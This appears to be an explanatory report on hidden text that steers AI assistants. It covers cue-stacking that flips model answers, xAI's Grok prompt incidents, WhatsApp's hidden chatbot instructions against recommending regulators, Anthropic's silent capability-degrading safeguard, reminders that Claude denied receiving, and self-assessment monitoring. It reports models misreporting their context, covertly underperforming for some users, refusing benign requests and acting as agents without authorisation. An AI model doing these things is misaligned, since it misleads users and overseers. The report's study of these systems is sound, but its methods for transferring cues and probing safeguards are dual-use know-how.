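Here β₀ is the starting point, and β₁(s₁) is the effect of having animal s₁ in first place. Suppose a model starts at even odds and each animal adds 0.5 to the log-odds. A single animal raises the probability of answering 7 from 50% to 62%, which is hard to notice. All ten together raise the log-odds to 5 and the probability to 99.3%. Qwen2.5-14B behaved much like this. One list of animals made it answer 7 with a probability of 99.3%, and another made it answer 5 with the same probability.

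Rewording a prompt can have the same effect. Boix-Adsera and Tessler placed a six-sentence story about a walk before the question of whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five greater ones. With the original wording, Qwen3-8B's answer was yes 6% of the time. When they paraphrased every sentence without changing the story, the answer was yes 99.93% of the time.

The simple sum worked fairly well across sixteen models answering without step-by-step reasoning. In the typical case, it accounted for about three quarters of the variation between prompts. Several commercial reasoning models were susceptible as well:

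| Model | What changed | Question | Lowest and highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Ten animals | Are you conscious? | "Yes" 0% and 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Ten animals | 5 or 7? | "5" 1% and 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Typing errors in a story | Cause one harm to prevent five? | "Yes" 31% and 87% |

The researchers chose these combinations because the models' answers already varied, so the table doesn't show that cues can overturn an answer a model always gives. In the tests on models without reasoning, the researchers tried every combination, and even there the cues often changed how likely each answer was without changing which was more likely.

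One set of cues looked much like real hidden context, with data about a request such as a session number, a time, a server region and a priority level. Changing these values moved Qwen3-14B from almost never choosing 5 to almost always choosing it, although the priority level accounted for a large share of that effect. Cues found on one model often worked on others, and the animal cues did so most reliably. Someone could therefore search for cues on a freely available model and use them on one with hidden weights.

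Detection is difficult because no single word has to look suspicious. Boix-Adsera and Tessler suggest defences such as rewording text at random before the model reads it, or averaging the answers to several versions. They have not shown that these work, and in preliminary tests the relative effects of cues could persist after they paraphrased the surrounding prompt. Their experiments cover only choices between two short answers, so it is unknown whether cues like these could steer longer replies, such as advice about which product to buy.

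## Standing instructions hidden in system prompts

A company that wants different answers from its assistant can usually add a sentence to the system prompt saying so, without relying on cues as faint as a list of animals. Because the software copies the system prompt into every conversation, the new sentence can affect every user within minutes. The model's weights stay the same, so nobody has to gather examples or wait for training. Deleting the sentence removes it from every later context just as quickly.

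Companies often use standing instructions to fix problems with a model. In 2025, Drew Breunig, who writes about AI, found many short additions in Claude's 17,000-word system prompt that he called "hotfixes", according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Anthropic used one to tell the model that Donald Trump was president, because its training data ended in October 2024. Willison quotes a more recent example from the system prompt of Claude Opus 5, which explains that Anthropic suspended access to two of its models in June 2026 to comply with US export controls and restored it on 1 July.

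Other ways of changing an assistant's behaviour take longer than editing its prompt. In 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that was obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge. To make it, researchers had to find the parts of the model's internal activity that represented the bridge and amplify them. Editing a prompt requires no such research, and a careless or unauthorised edit can reach users before anyone has tested it. This happened repeatedly in 2025 at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok replies to posts that mention it on the social network X.

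### Grok and criticism of Musk and Trump, February 2025

In February 2025, X users found a new line in Grok's system prompt: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported the company's explanation. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed that Grok had temporarily refused to use such sources. He blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone, and who had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". According to Babuschkin, Musk was not involved, and xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. (The Future of Life Institute dates the incident to February 2024, but Nolan's report appeared on 24 February 2025, a week after the release of Grok 3.)

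The evidence here is unusually good because users could read the line, the company confirmed it, and the answers changed as one would expect from it. Babuschkin argued that the system had worked as it should, since xAI's open prompts let outsiders catch the problem.

In tests that April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that xAI may have used further training or adjusted the probabilities of certain outputs. The change may have come some time after the February incident, because when Nolan asked Grok the question, it answered that Musk "amplifies disinformation".

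### The "white genocide" replies, May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in answers to unrelated questions. One user asked about the salary of the baseball player Max Scherzer and received a discussion of attacks on white farmers. Another asked about a picture of a dog and got a similar reply. These replies continued for several hours.

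xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", and whoever made it had got around the company's code review. xAI did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

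The exact wording is less certain than in the February case. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci received a purported copy of the altered prompt from Grok, but Platformer warned against trusting it. That text also included an instruction to be sceptical of mainstream narratives. The next day Grok cast doubt on the accepted number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, which The Decoder suggested might be a side effect of the same instruction.

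Grok's replies were conspicuous partly because the line about South Africa was in the prompt even when users asked about baseball, and the model treated it as relevant. A line that applied only to questions about South Africa would have attracted far less attention.

### The antisemitic replies, July 2025

Over the weekend of 4 July 2025, xAI added lines to Grok's published prompt. They included instructions to assume that some information from the media was biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims, provided they were well substantiated (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*). On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler" (Engadget, 2025, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*).

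According to xAI, whose explanation the web page *Groks instructies* reproduces in full, a change to the software that prepares Grok's input on X accidentally added an old set of instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. Willison had at first blamed the new lines, which seemed the obvious cause. xAI switched Grok off on X at 3:13 p.m. the next day, about 16 hours after the change.

To find the cause, xAI's staff used ablation, which means removing parts of the text and checking whether the behaviour goes away. They blamed three instructions:

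- Grok should tell it like it is and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Grok should understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect these in its response.
- Grok should "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", without repeating what the post already contained.

None of these instructions mentions Jews or Hitler, and the last two look like ordinary advice on style. xAI said they led Grok to go along with the posts it was answering, including hateful ones. Musk had made a similar point on 9 July when he called Grok "too compliant to user prompts". Anyone reading the February line could have predicted its effect, but a reviewer could easily have approved at least two of these instructions.

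xAI's account has some support. The company said that its other services built on Grok models were unaffected, which suggests that the added text mattered. But those services may not have had hostile threads from X in their context, and xAI gave no figures from its ablation tests. The developer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, doubted that a prompt could fully explain the behaviour, because small edits to the prompts of other companies' models do not turn them into Nazis. Willison added that if the prompt did unlock the behaviour, then xAI had been laxer about safety than its competitors. The text may have set off the replies, and xAI's training may also have done too little to prevent them.

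The instructions xAI blamed were also missing from the prompts it had published. Even so, xAI soon edited the system prompt again to fix other problems. Users had found that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own, and that when asked its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI added lines telling the model to rely on its own analysis and to distrust what outside sources wrote about it.

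### WhatsApp's hidden help text, October 2026

On 8 October 2026, Redact, a company that sells software for deleting personal data, noticed text in the code of the help pages for WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, that browsers never displayed. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026), by Redact's founder, describes how the company then read all 545 pages linked from the help centre and found 102 hidden blocks on 80 of them. *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the blocks were near a page element called "HelpContentGalaxyLLMInclude", in which LLM stands for large language model.

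One block concerned people who want to delete their account but have lost their phone or number. WhatsApp allows deletion only from inside the app on the user's main phone, so these people have to wait for automatic deletion, which happens 30 days after deactivation or generally after 120 days without use (365 in the US). The hidden text repeated these periods, then added: "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." It also barred the chatbot from suggesting that WhatsApp could delete the account manually or recommending the use of another phone with an active number.

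Another block applied when a user mentioned a lawyer, a court or legal action. The chatbot then had to refer the user to "a qualified legal professional" and follow a list of prohibitions. One prohibition was "Do not reference, cite, or interpret data protection or privacy regulations", which applied even when the user had brought up those regulations.

WIRED reported the findings on 19 October. WhatsApp told the magazine that the instructions were for its support chatbot and had appeared in the pages because of a bug, which it had fixed. A spokesperson said the company wanted its chatbots to give the best advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice". Redact had still found the hidden text on 15 October, but it was gone when Redact checked again early on 18 October.

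The reply is a reasonable defence of the second block, since a chatbot that misstates the law could do real harm. It is a weaker defence of the first, because telling people they can complain to a regulator is hardly legal advice. WhatsApp itself tells them this in its European privacy policy, which names the Irish Data Protection Commission. The rule against promising manual deletion might only have kept the chatbot from offering something the support staff could not do, although the same policy gives users the right to request erasure.

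Redact has a commercial interest in stories like this, but other sources confirm that the text existed. The Internet Archive has a copy of the account deletion page from 9 October that contains the instructions, and WhatsApp acknowledged them. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) points out that Redact collected the instructions but did not test the chatbot's answers, so it is unclear whether the chatbot obeyed. It is also unclear how the text reached the model. If the software supplied each help page only when a question concerned it, these were inserted text rather than standing instructions.

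### The goblin rule in Codex

A ban on a subject can also be harmless. In April 2026, the public learned of a line that forbids OpenAI's coding tool Codex to talk about goblins. People could read the line because OpenAI had posted it on GitHub, a site for sharing code, as part of making Codex open source, according to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*.

OpenAI later explained that GPT-5.5 was already in training when the company found the cause of the goblin habit in earlier models, so the correction came too late. Employees noticed the habit when they began testing the model in Codex, and OpenAI added the line to reduce it. The company also published a command for users who want the model to mention the creatures again.

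The line makes an exception for relevant creatures, so someone writing a game about goblins can still get help. WhatsApp's rule about privacy law applied even to users who asked about it directly.

### Measuring the effect of a hidden line about the user

*Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested how answers change when information about the user is in the system prompt instead of the user's own message. The study used six commercial models from 2024 and 50 descriptions of people, such as Black, socialist or deaf, based largely on the categories that European data protection law treats as sensitive. In four conditions, either the system prompt or the user's message named the user's group or hinted at it through tastes and habits. The fifth, a control, had no such information.

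In the first experiment, the models wrote 200 words about each group for each kind of user. A separate program scored how negative each description was. If s_ij is the score when the user belongs to group i and the text describes group j, the measure of bias for group j is

B_j = max_i s_ij − min_i s_ij

For example, if scores for a description of centrists range from 0.10 for one kind of user to 0.70 for another, B_j is 0.60. The researchers averaged B_j over all the described groups, then subtracted the average for the user's message from the average for the system prompt. A positive difference means that the descriptions varied more when the system prompt named the user's group.

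| Company | Smaller model | Difference | Larger model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | −0.003 | GPT-4o | 0.127 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.227 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.335 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 0.062 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.197 |

The difference was larger for the bigger model from each company, and close to zero for GPT-4o mini. For example, when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo". When the user's message gave the same information, it wrote that they "typically occupy the middle ground of the political spectrum".

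However, the two conditions differed in wording as well as position. The user's message contained only "I am" followed by the group. The system prompt named the group and also included an instruction to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". A model that slanted its answers towards a socialist may just have been following that instruction. Some models wrote as if they belonged to the group. Isolating the effect of position would have required using the same words in both places. The experiment is stronger evidence that one hidden sentence about the user can change the tone of an answer than that the sentence's position causes the change.

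In the second experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, on matters such as healthcare and disaster response. Neumann and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which counts the pairs of cases that two rankings put in the same order (C) and in opposite orders (D). Without ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. In one scenario about organ transplants, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, C, B, D when the system prompt identified the user as Black, and A, B, C, D when the user's message did. Only one of the six pairs changed order, so τ is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

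In five of the six models, all but Claude 3.5 Haiku, the system prompt moved the rankings further from the control than the user's message did when the prompts named the group. When the prompts only hinted at the group, the larger models showed the opposite pattern. These results are weaker than those of the first experiment, and the extra instruction in the system prompt also affects them.

### How common such instructions are

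It is much harder to estimate how many assistants have instructions that work against their users, because the known cases came to light in unusual ways. Users could read xAI's prompt in February 2025, Grok's answers in May and July were obviously strange, and a bug exposed the text of WhatsApp's prompt. None of this would have revealed a line in a secret prompt telling an assistant to leave one option out of an answer without saying so.

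WhatsApp's help centre had 102 blocks, most of them routine, such as notes that clarified confusing words or described paid plans. A few protected users, including an instruction that the chatbot never suggest entering a false age. The Hacker News found only a few that resembled the two about regulators and privacy law. One of these described waiting as "the ONLY correct answer" for users who had lost their number.

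Neumann has since worked with Yulu Pi and Jatinder Singh on a broader study, summarised by RC Trust (2026), the German research centre where they work. They analysed 1,309 real-world system prompts and asked users for their views. Of the participants, 89% wanted more transparency about system prompts and 79% wanted some control over them. But even a large collection may miss the prompts that companies most want to keep secret, because researchers can only study those they can obtain.

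## Text inserted when a classifier flags a conversation

Companies were adding words to users' requests before ChatGPT existed. In July 2022, OpenAI announced a new technique for its image generator in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL-E 2*. The technique applied to requests that mention a person without giving a race or gender, such as a request for a firefighter. It was meant to make the people in the pictures more varied, but OpenAI did not explain how it worked.

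Users soon found a likely answer by asking for a person holding a sign without specifying the sign's words. Some of the pictures had signs that read "black" or "female", which the users had not typed. The simplest explanation, which press reports that month also gave, is that OpenAI's software had added these words to the end of the request and the image model had drawn them as the text of the sign.

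This test worked because an image model can paint hidden text onto a sign. A text assistant seldom reveals an inserted line so plainly, and its software may insert the line in only a tiny share of conversations.

### From a flag to a changed answer

In an assistant with a classifier, the process can have five steps:

1. The classifier reads the new message, or the whole conversation, and gives it a score for some category, such as poisons.
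2. A rule compares the score with a threshold.
3. If the score is high enough, software adds text to the context or rewrites part of the prompt.
4. The model continues the changed context, so its answer may differ from the one it would otherwise have given.
5. The product shows the user a notice, or it shows nothing.

Suppose the company behind the garden shop's model sets its threshold for poisons at 0.60. A customer asks how to "kill" slugs, the message scores 0.64, and the software adds the line about doses. Another customer asks how to "get rid of" slugs, that message scores 0.41, and the customer learns how many pellets to use. (The scores are invented.) Both customers wanted the same thing, and neither has any reason to suspect that the choice of verb affected the answer.

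A lower classifier threshold flags more of the requests the company worries about, but also more harmless ones. Someone checking such a system would therefore need the threshold and the classifier's scores as well as the inserted text.

According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, the company's classifiers are Claude models prompted or fine-tuned to detect particular violations, and several can monitor the same conversation. If one flags a likely request for spam or malware, for example, software can add instructions to Claude's system prompt to steer the answer. When Anthropic's checks find a harmful kind of output, the company can also take the slower route of editing the system prompt of a model already in use or changing how it rewards models in training.

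Anthropic's Usage Policy gives users some general notice of this by stating that the company may "block or modify model outputs" when a user's input breaks the policy. ConductAtlas' *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement*, a commentary on that clause, interprets it as permission to alter answers without telling the user. The clause itself does not mention notification, so users can't tell from it whether to expect any.

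A company can also write the condition into the system prompt and let the model decide when it applies. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found such rules in Anthropic's published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1. One forbids Claude to reproduce song lyrics, and once Claude has declined such a request, it must keep declining reworded versions for the rest of the conversation. Another covers famous cartoon characters, even if the user only describes them. The prompt's example is a parent who wants a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. When Willison tried this request, Claude declined to draw Sonic and offered a skateboarding axolotl instead. Like a classifier's insertions, these rules affect only some conversations, but anyone can read both the condition and the instruction.

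### Claude's named reminders

Anthropic has published the names of some of the texts it may insert. The system prompt it released for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 tells the model to expect reminders and warnings from the company, either because a classifier has reacted to the user's message or because some other condition has been met. It lists six:

- an image reminder
- a cyber warning
- a system warning
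- an ethics reminder
- an "ip_reminder", presumably about intellectual property
- a long-conversation reminder, which is supposed to help Claude keep to its instructions in long chats

In the prompt, Anthropic also tells Claude that it will never use reminders to loosen Claude's restrictions, and that users can imitate the reminders. The prompt does not include the wording of the reminders or the exact conditions that trigger them.

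The published prompts are also incomplete in other ways. For current models, Anthropic's *System prompts* gives one version of the core prompt, which the company uses in some chats with web search turned off. Willison noticed that the Fable 5.1 version no longer mentioned a tool for ending conversations, and asked the model about it. Claude described detailed rules for the tool and said they came from separate blocks of text that software adds depending on which features are on. Models can invent such explanations, but this one is plausible because the previous published prompt mentioned the tool.

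In May 2026, the developer usize tried to detect one of the reminders from outside by sending Claude "How are you?" spelled backwards, hoping the odd text would trigger a safeguard (usize, 2026, *The First Rule of Ethics Reminders*). Claude's visible reasoning included the sentence "The ethics reminder seems to have triggered automatically, but there's nothing harmful here." When usize asked about the reminder in the next message, Claude said there wasn't one.

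The same thing happened in a second conversation, where usize showed Claude a screenshot of its earlier reasoning. Claude answered "Ah, got me!" and talked about its system prompt, but then suggested that the whole thing might be a hallucination. In a later attempt, Claude referred in its reasoning to an instruction not to make users aware of the reminder. When usize replied that Claude had leaked part of the text, the conversation was cut off. After that, the product moved each of usize's tests from Claude Opus 4.7 to the older Sonnet 4.

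usize suspected that the software adds the reminder for a single turn and then takes it out again. That would explain the denials. By the next message, the inserted text would have gone from Claude's context, and the model would have nothing to report.

Claude may also have made the reminder up. Models often give false accounts of their own workings, and a person who keeps asking the same question in the same way can get a consistent false account. As a control, usize thought of repeating the test with a "reversed text reminder" that almost certainly does not exist. If Claude had confirmed that one too, its statements about the ethics reminder would have been weak evidence. But every request of this kind now went to Sonnet 4, even in private chats, so usize could not run the control on the model that had mentioned the reminder.

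usize thought it significant that Claude had brought up the reminder before anyone asked about it. However, Claude also told usize that its system prompt mentions an ethics reminder, which fits the prompt Anthropic published for Opus 4.5. A model whose prompt mentions the reminder could mistake other strange text for it. The cut-off and the change of model are better evidence because the software around the model controls them. They suggest that some safeguard had reacted to the account, though it may not have inserted any text. When usize later gave Claude a draft of the blog post, Claude again treated the reminder as real, but the draft itself argued that it was.

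### The silent safeguards in Claude Fable 5

A few weeks later, Anthropic itself announced a hidden change to Claude's answers. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. The two models have the same weights, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards. Its new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation attempts (training another model on Claude's outputs), and work on frontier (the most advanced) AI models.

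If a request set off one of the first three safeguards, an older model answered it and the user saw a notice. The safeguard for frontier AI development would "not be visible to the user", according to Willison's quotation from the original system card, the document Anthropic published with the release. Fable 5 would still answer the request itself, but less effectively. The card's examples of affected work were pretraining pipelines (the software for a model's initial training), systems that spread training over many machines, and AI chip design.

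The card named prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning as possible methods. It estimated that these methods would affect about 0.03% of traffic, "concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations".

| | Cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation | Frontier AI development, 9 June | Frontier AI development, after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model answers in Claude's apps | An older Claude Opus model | Fable 5, made less effective | Claude Opus 4.8 |
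| Does the user see a notice? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can the user tell a flag from an ordinary bad answer? | Yes | No | Yes |

The safeguard affected an average of 0.03% of requests, but the share could have been much higher for the organisations concerned. Suppose all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic, the safeguard would have weakened responses to 30% of their requests. If they were heavy users who sent 1% of the traffic, the figure would have been 3%. Anthropic did not say how much traffic they sent.

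Anthropic said it added the restriction because Claude might speed up other developers who build equally powerful systems without equally good protections. It said it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but it argued that a technical restriction would keep Claude from helping the developers most willing to break those terms.

#### Which method Anthropic used

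The Fable 5 case may not have involved inserted text. Prompt modification was one of three listed methods, and the phrase "methods such as" leaves room for others. According to Anthropic's revised system card, the first version "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", but this could describe any of the three.

According to the same part of the card, early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in running copies of Mythos 5, which led to what Anthropic calls apparent distress. Such failures seem more likely to come from altering a model's internal activity than from adding a sentence to its prompt, though a confusing or contradictory instruction might also cause them. Anthropic measured signs of distress in the model's text and internal activity, and found no increase in the launched version compared with the model without the safeguard.

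Anthropic also gave Claude models internal documents about the plan and interviewed them about it. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and the card states that Anthropic had resolved the central ones by launch. The card does not list the concerns, so readers cannot tell whether the model objected to the concealment.

#### The reaction

Criticism began within hours of the release. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, traced it to the paragraph in the system card. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* instead reports that researchers found Fable 5 was quietly rerouting their requests to a lesser model. This contradicts the original card, which ruled out switching to another model. The protest seems to have started with people who read about the safeguard, and it is unclear whether anyone had noticed its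 effects.

Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it appalling to lose access to leading models "in an under the table fashion" and described Anthropic as "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

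Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that Fable 5 would become "a bit dumb" when someone asked for help with the AI side of Alzheimer's research. The safeguard might never have affected such work, since the card's examples concern the tools for building large models.

Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from developing frontier models with Claude, whether its motive was safety, competition or both, but he considered the silent version of the restriction a serious mistake. Willison welcomed the end of the concealment but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals. The case also set off a wider debate over whether companies should be allowed to keep such triggers secret.

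In the system card, Anthropic assesses the risk that a misaligned model, one pursuing aims its developers did not intend, might undermine research at other AI companies. The silent safeguard would have made it hard for a researcher at one of those companies to tell whether Anthropic had weakened an answer on purpose or a misaligned model had done so by itself. The original card's discussion of this risk included a footnote about the alignment of models with the silent safeguard, but Anthropic deleted the footnote when it changed the safeguard.

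#### The reversal

On 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic told WIRED and Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go to Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice each time, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. Developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal.

Willison reproduces a statement from Anthropic's developer account explaining why the company had chosen to hide the safeguard. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it takes time to make one robust enough. The company could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly "with very few false positives", meaning few flags on requests the safeguard was not meant to catch.

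The argument has some force. A notice shows a user that a request was flagged, and someone who collects enough notices can learn roughly which requests the classifier flags. To compensate, the company may broaden the classifier, which then stops more harmless requests. Anthropic warned Fortune that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. In the revised card, it acknowledges that it put robustness and coverage first in order to launch sooner, and would work on precision afterwards. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, had already called the launch safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

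Anthropic published the revised card on 11 June. Its changelog mentions an earlier version of the safeguard, but the original paragraph is gone, and readers now have to find it in quotations by Willison and others. The new text adds that developers can choose automatic fallback in the API, and the response then records the switch. Some other Claude products always fall back and send an event that software can log when they do.

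### Mistakes that nobody can report

Anthropic did not publish the silent safeguard's error rate, which matters even when a classifier flags very few requests. Suppose a classifier flags 300 out of 1,000,000 requests, which is the 0.03% that Anthropic estimated. If the million include 100 requests that the company wants to stop, and the classifier catches 90 of them, the other 210 flagged requests are false positives.

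| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other requests | 210 | 999,690 | 999,900 |
| Total | 300 | 999,700 | 1,000,000 |

The other 210 flags are mistakes, so 70% of the flagged requests are harmless. The company could still fairly say the classifier has a very low false-positive rate, because it flags only 210 of 999,900 harmless requests, or 0.021%. The percentages differ so much because harmless requests outnumber real targets by almost ten thousand to one.

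The result depends heavily on how many real targets there are:

share of flags that are mistakes = 1 − (real targets × share caught) / flags

If there were 300 real targets instead of 100 and the classifier still caught 90% of them, 270 of the 300 flags would be correct and only 30, or 10%, would be mistakes. Anthropic's statement about "very few false positives" is compatible with either case.

If the safeguard is silent, the 210 people with harmless requests get weaker answers and will probably blame the model or their own wording. They cannot report a mistake they don't know about, so the company never receives the complaints that would help it improve the classifier. It would have to find the errors by reviewing flagged requests itself. If the safeguard is visible, the same people see that another model has answered, and they can object. (An outsider could also look for weakened answers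 statistically, by comparing many similar requests.)

### A hidden question after every reply

Anthropic also inserts text that cannot affect the answer, because the software adds it after Claude has finished writing. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe the method, which runs on Fable 5 and later models. After each reply, software appends a short instruction, something like "Please reflect on the safety of this conversation". Claude then produces a brief assessment that the user does not see. It covers:

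- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request
- what kind of harm it involves
- how urgently a human should review it
- whether Claude refused
- what led to the assessment, in one sentence

The inserted text reverses the usual pipeline by making the model itself act as the classifier. Other classifiers still handle blocking in real time. The instruction and the assessment do not carry over into the next turn, so Claude can no longer read them if a user asks about them in the next message.

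The method takes little extra computation because the model has just processed the whole conversation and the results are still cached, while a separate classifier would have to process it all again. According to 凤凰网's *Fable 5.5测试曝光，Claude每次回答后，还会执行一条你看不到的指令* (2026), a Chinese news report, the instruction has about a dozen tokens and the assessment about ten, presumably when Claude finds nothing wrong. The report puts the extra computation at under 2% and says Anthropic does not charge users for it.

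#### How Anthropic trained it

The instruction is too short to include Anthropic's detailed safety rules, so Claude has to learn in training what to flag. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026) describes two stages.

In the first, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full rules and wrote sample assessments of many conversations. Anthropic then fine-tuned Claude on these samples. If a training example consists of a conversation, the instruction and an assessment with the tokens a₁ to aₙ, the loss is

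L = −Σ log p(aᵢ | conversation, instruction, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

The sum includes only the tokens of the assessment. Claude therefore learns to judge a conversation that may contain a harmful request and a harmful answer, without being trained to write either.

The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model produces assessments and is trained to favor those that score well. The score had six parts: whether Claude used the right format, flagged the right conversations, chose the right category of harm, chose the right subcategory, and correctly reported a refusal, and how close its priority rating was to the stronger model's.

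The instruction is therefore both a plain request and a trained trigger. Anyone who read it could guess its purpose, but the standard Claude applies is in the weights. Zhang and colleagues give their sentence only as an illustration, so the exact wording is also unpublished.

#### What the detection rates mean

On Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considers potentially harmful and 94% of those it gives high priority, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another AI system that has more time and fuller instructions, so if that system misjudges a type of conversation, Claude can make the same mistake without lowering its score. 凤凰网 lists this among the method's limits, since Claude learned its judgments from a stronger model and may share its blind spots.

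A rate of 1% is also much higher than the 0.021% in the earlier example. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that 1,000 of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful. Self-assessment would flag 780 of them, along with 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so about 93% of the flags would be wrong.

A single flag is therefore weak evidence, and Anthropic does not treat one as proof of a violation. It adds up the flags for each organisation and refers organisations with several high-priority flags to its safety team. An organisation with 100 harmless conversations would get one false flag on average. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of it getting ten or more would be less than one in ten million.

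In practice, Claude's mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A security company may spend all day on conversations that look like attacks, and Claude could misjudge many of them for the same reason. Anthropic can reduce the problem by adding a line to the hidden instruction, such as one saying that a certain team has permission to look for flaws in a certain program. For serious cases, a separate classifier evaluates the conversation using the full rules. People then make a decision, which may lead to a ban or a report to the authorities.

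Three other results give a better idea of how well the method works:

- **Model size:** in a test of four models, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both at a false-positive rate of 1%.
- **New kinds of misuse:** when the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, detection of the missing category hardly fell. For fraud it stayed above 80%.
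- **Live blocking:** when the researchers used self-assessment to block attacks as they happened, attackers still succeeded 54% of the time, down from 79%.

The last result helps explain why Anthropic hides the assessments. Each live block would show attackers that they had been noticed, a problem the company raised in June about visible safeguards. A hidden assessment does not alert them. However, the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) points out that harmless users also cannot tell whether Claude has flagged them or which ordinary discussions it has misunderstood.

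In one case, the method flagged more than 100,000 severe violations involving child abuse from a single API customer, and Anthropic sent evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September 2026, it led the company to a group using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams. It has also detected cases in which Claude, working as an agent, took actions its user had not authorised.

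Those last cases are encouraging, but self-assessment is a weak check on Claude's own conduct. A model that deceived the user in its answer could do the same in its assessment. In *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, O'Shei (2026) objects more broadly that a separate classifier may understand less of a conversation, but is not influenced by whatever led Claude to give a harmful answer. O'Shei expects companies to use both self-assessment and separate classifiers.

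#### What Anthropic disclosed, and when

Self-assessment had been finding misuse since June 2026, the month Fable 5 came out. Zhang and colleagues' description of the method is dated 16 October. News coverage followed at the end of the month, after Anthropic announced the method on X. Many of the comments 凤凰网 saw accused the company of appointing itself the moral police.

Users can find out what the assessments contain and how often they agree with a stronger classifier, but cannot see the assessments of their own conversations. Self-assessment does not run on traffic from customers whose contracts forbid Anthropic to store their data. On 24 November, the company opened a public test of a separate system for these customers, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the system helps them spot misuse spread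 over many requests while the conversations stay in their own cloud storage.

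## Reading the hidden text: leaks, extraction and client software

Companies seldom show hidden text to users. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reports that most providers keep their system prompts confidential and instruct their models not to reveal them.

Outsiders obtain hidden text in three ways. Companies sometimes expose it by accident, and users sometimes extract it by getting the model to repeat it. Some of it also passes through software on the user's own machine, where a patient developer can read it.

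### Leaks

A leak is good evidence of the wording because the text comes from the company's own files, as it did with WhatsApp's help pages. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had a similar leak at the end of March 2026. Companies usually scramble a program's source code before they publish it, but according to *Inside Claude Code*, version 2.1.88 included a source map, a file that links the scrambled code to the original. Chaofan Shou, an intern at the startup Solayer Labs, used the source map to recover the original code and published it.

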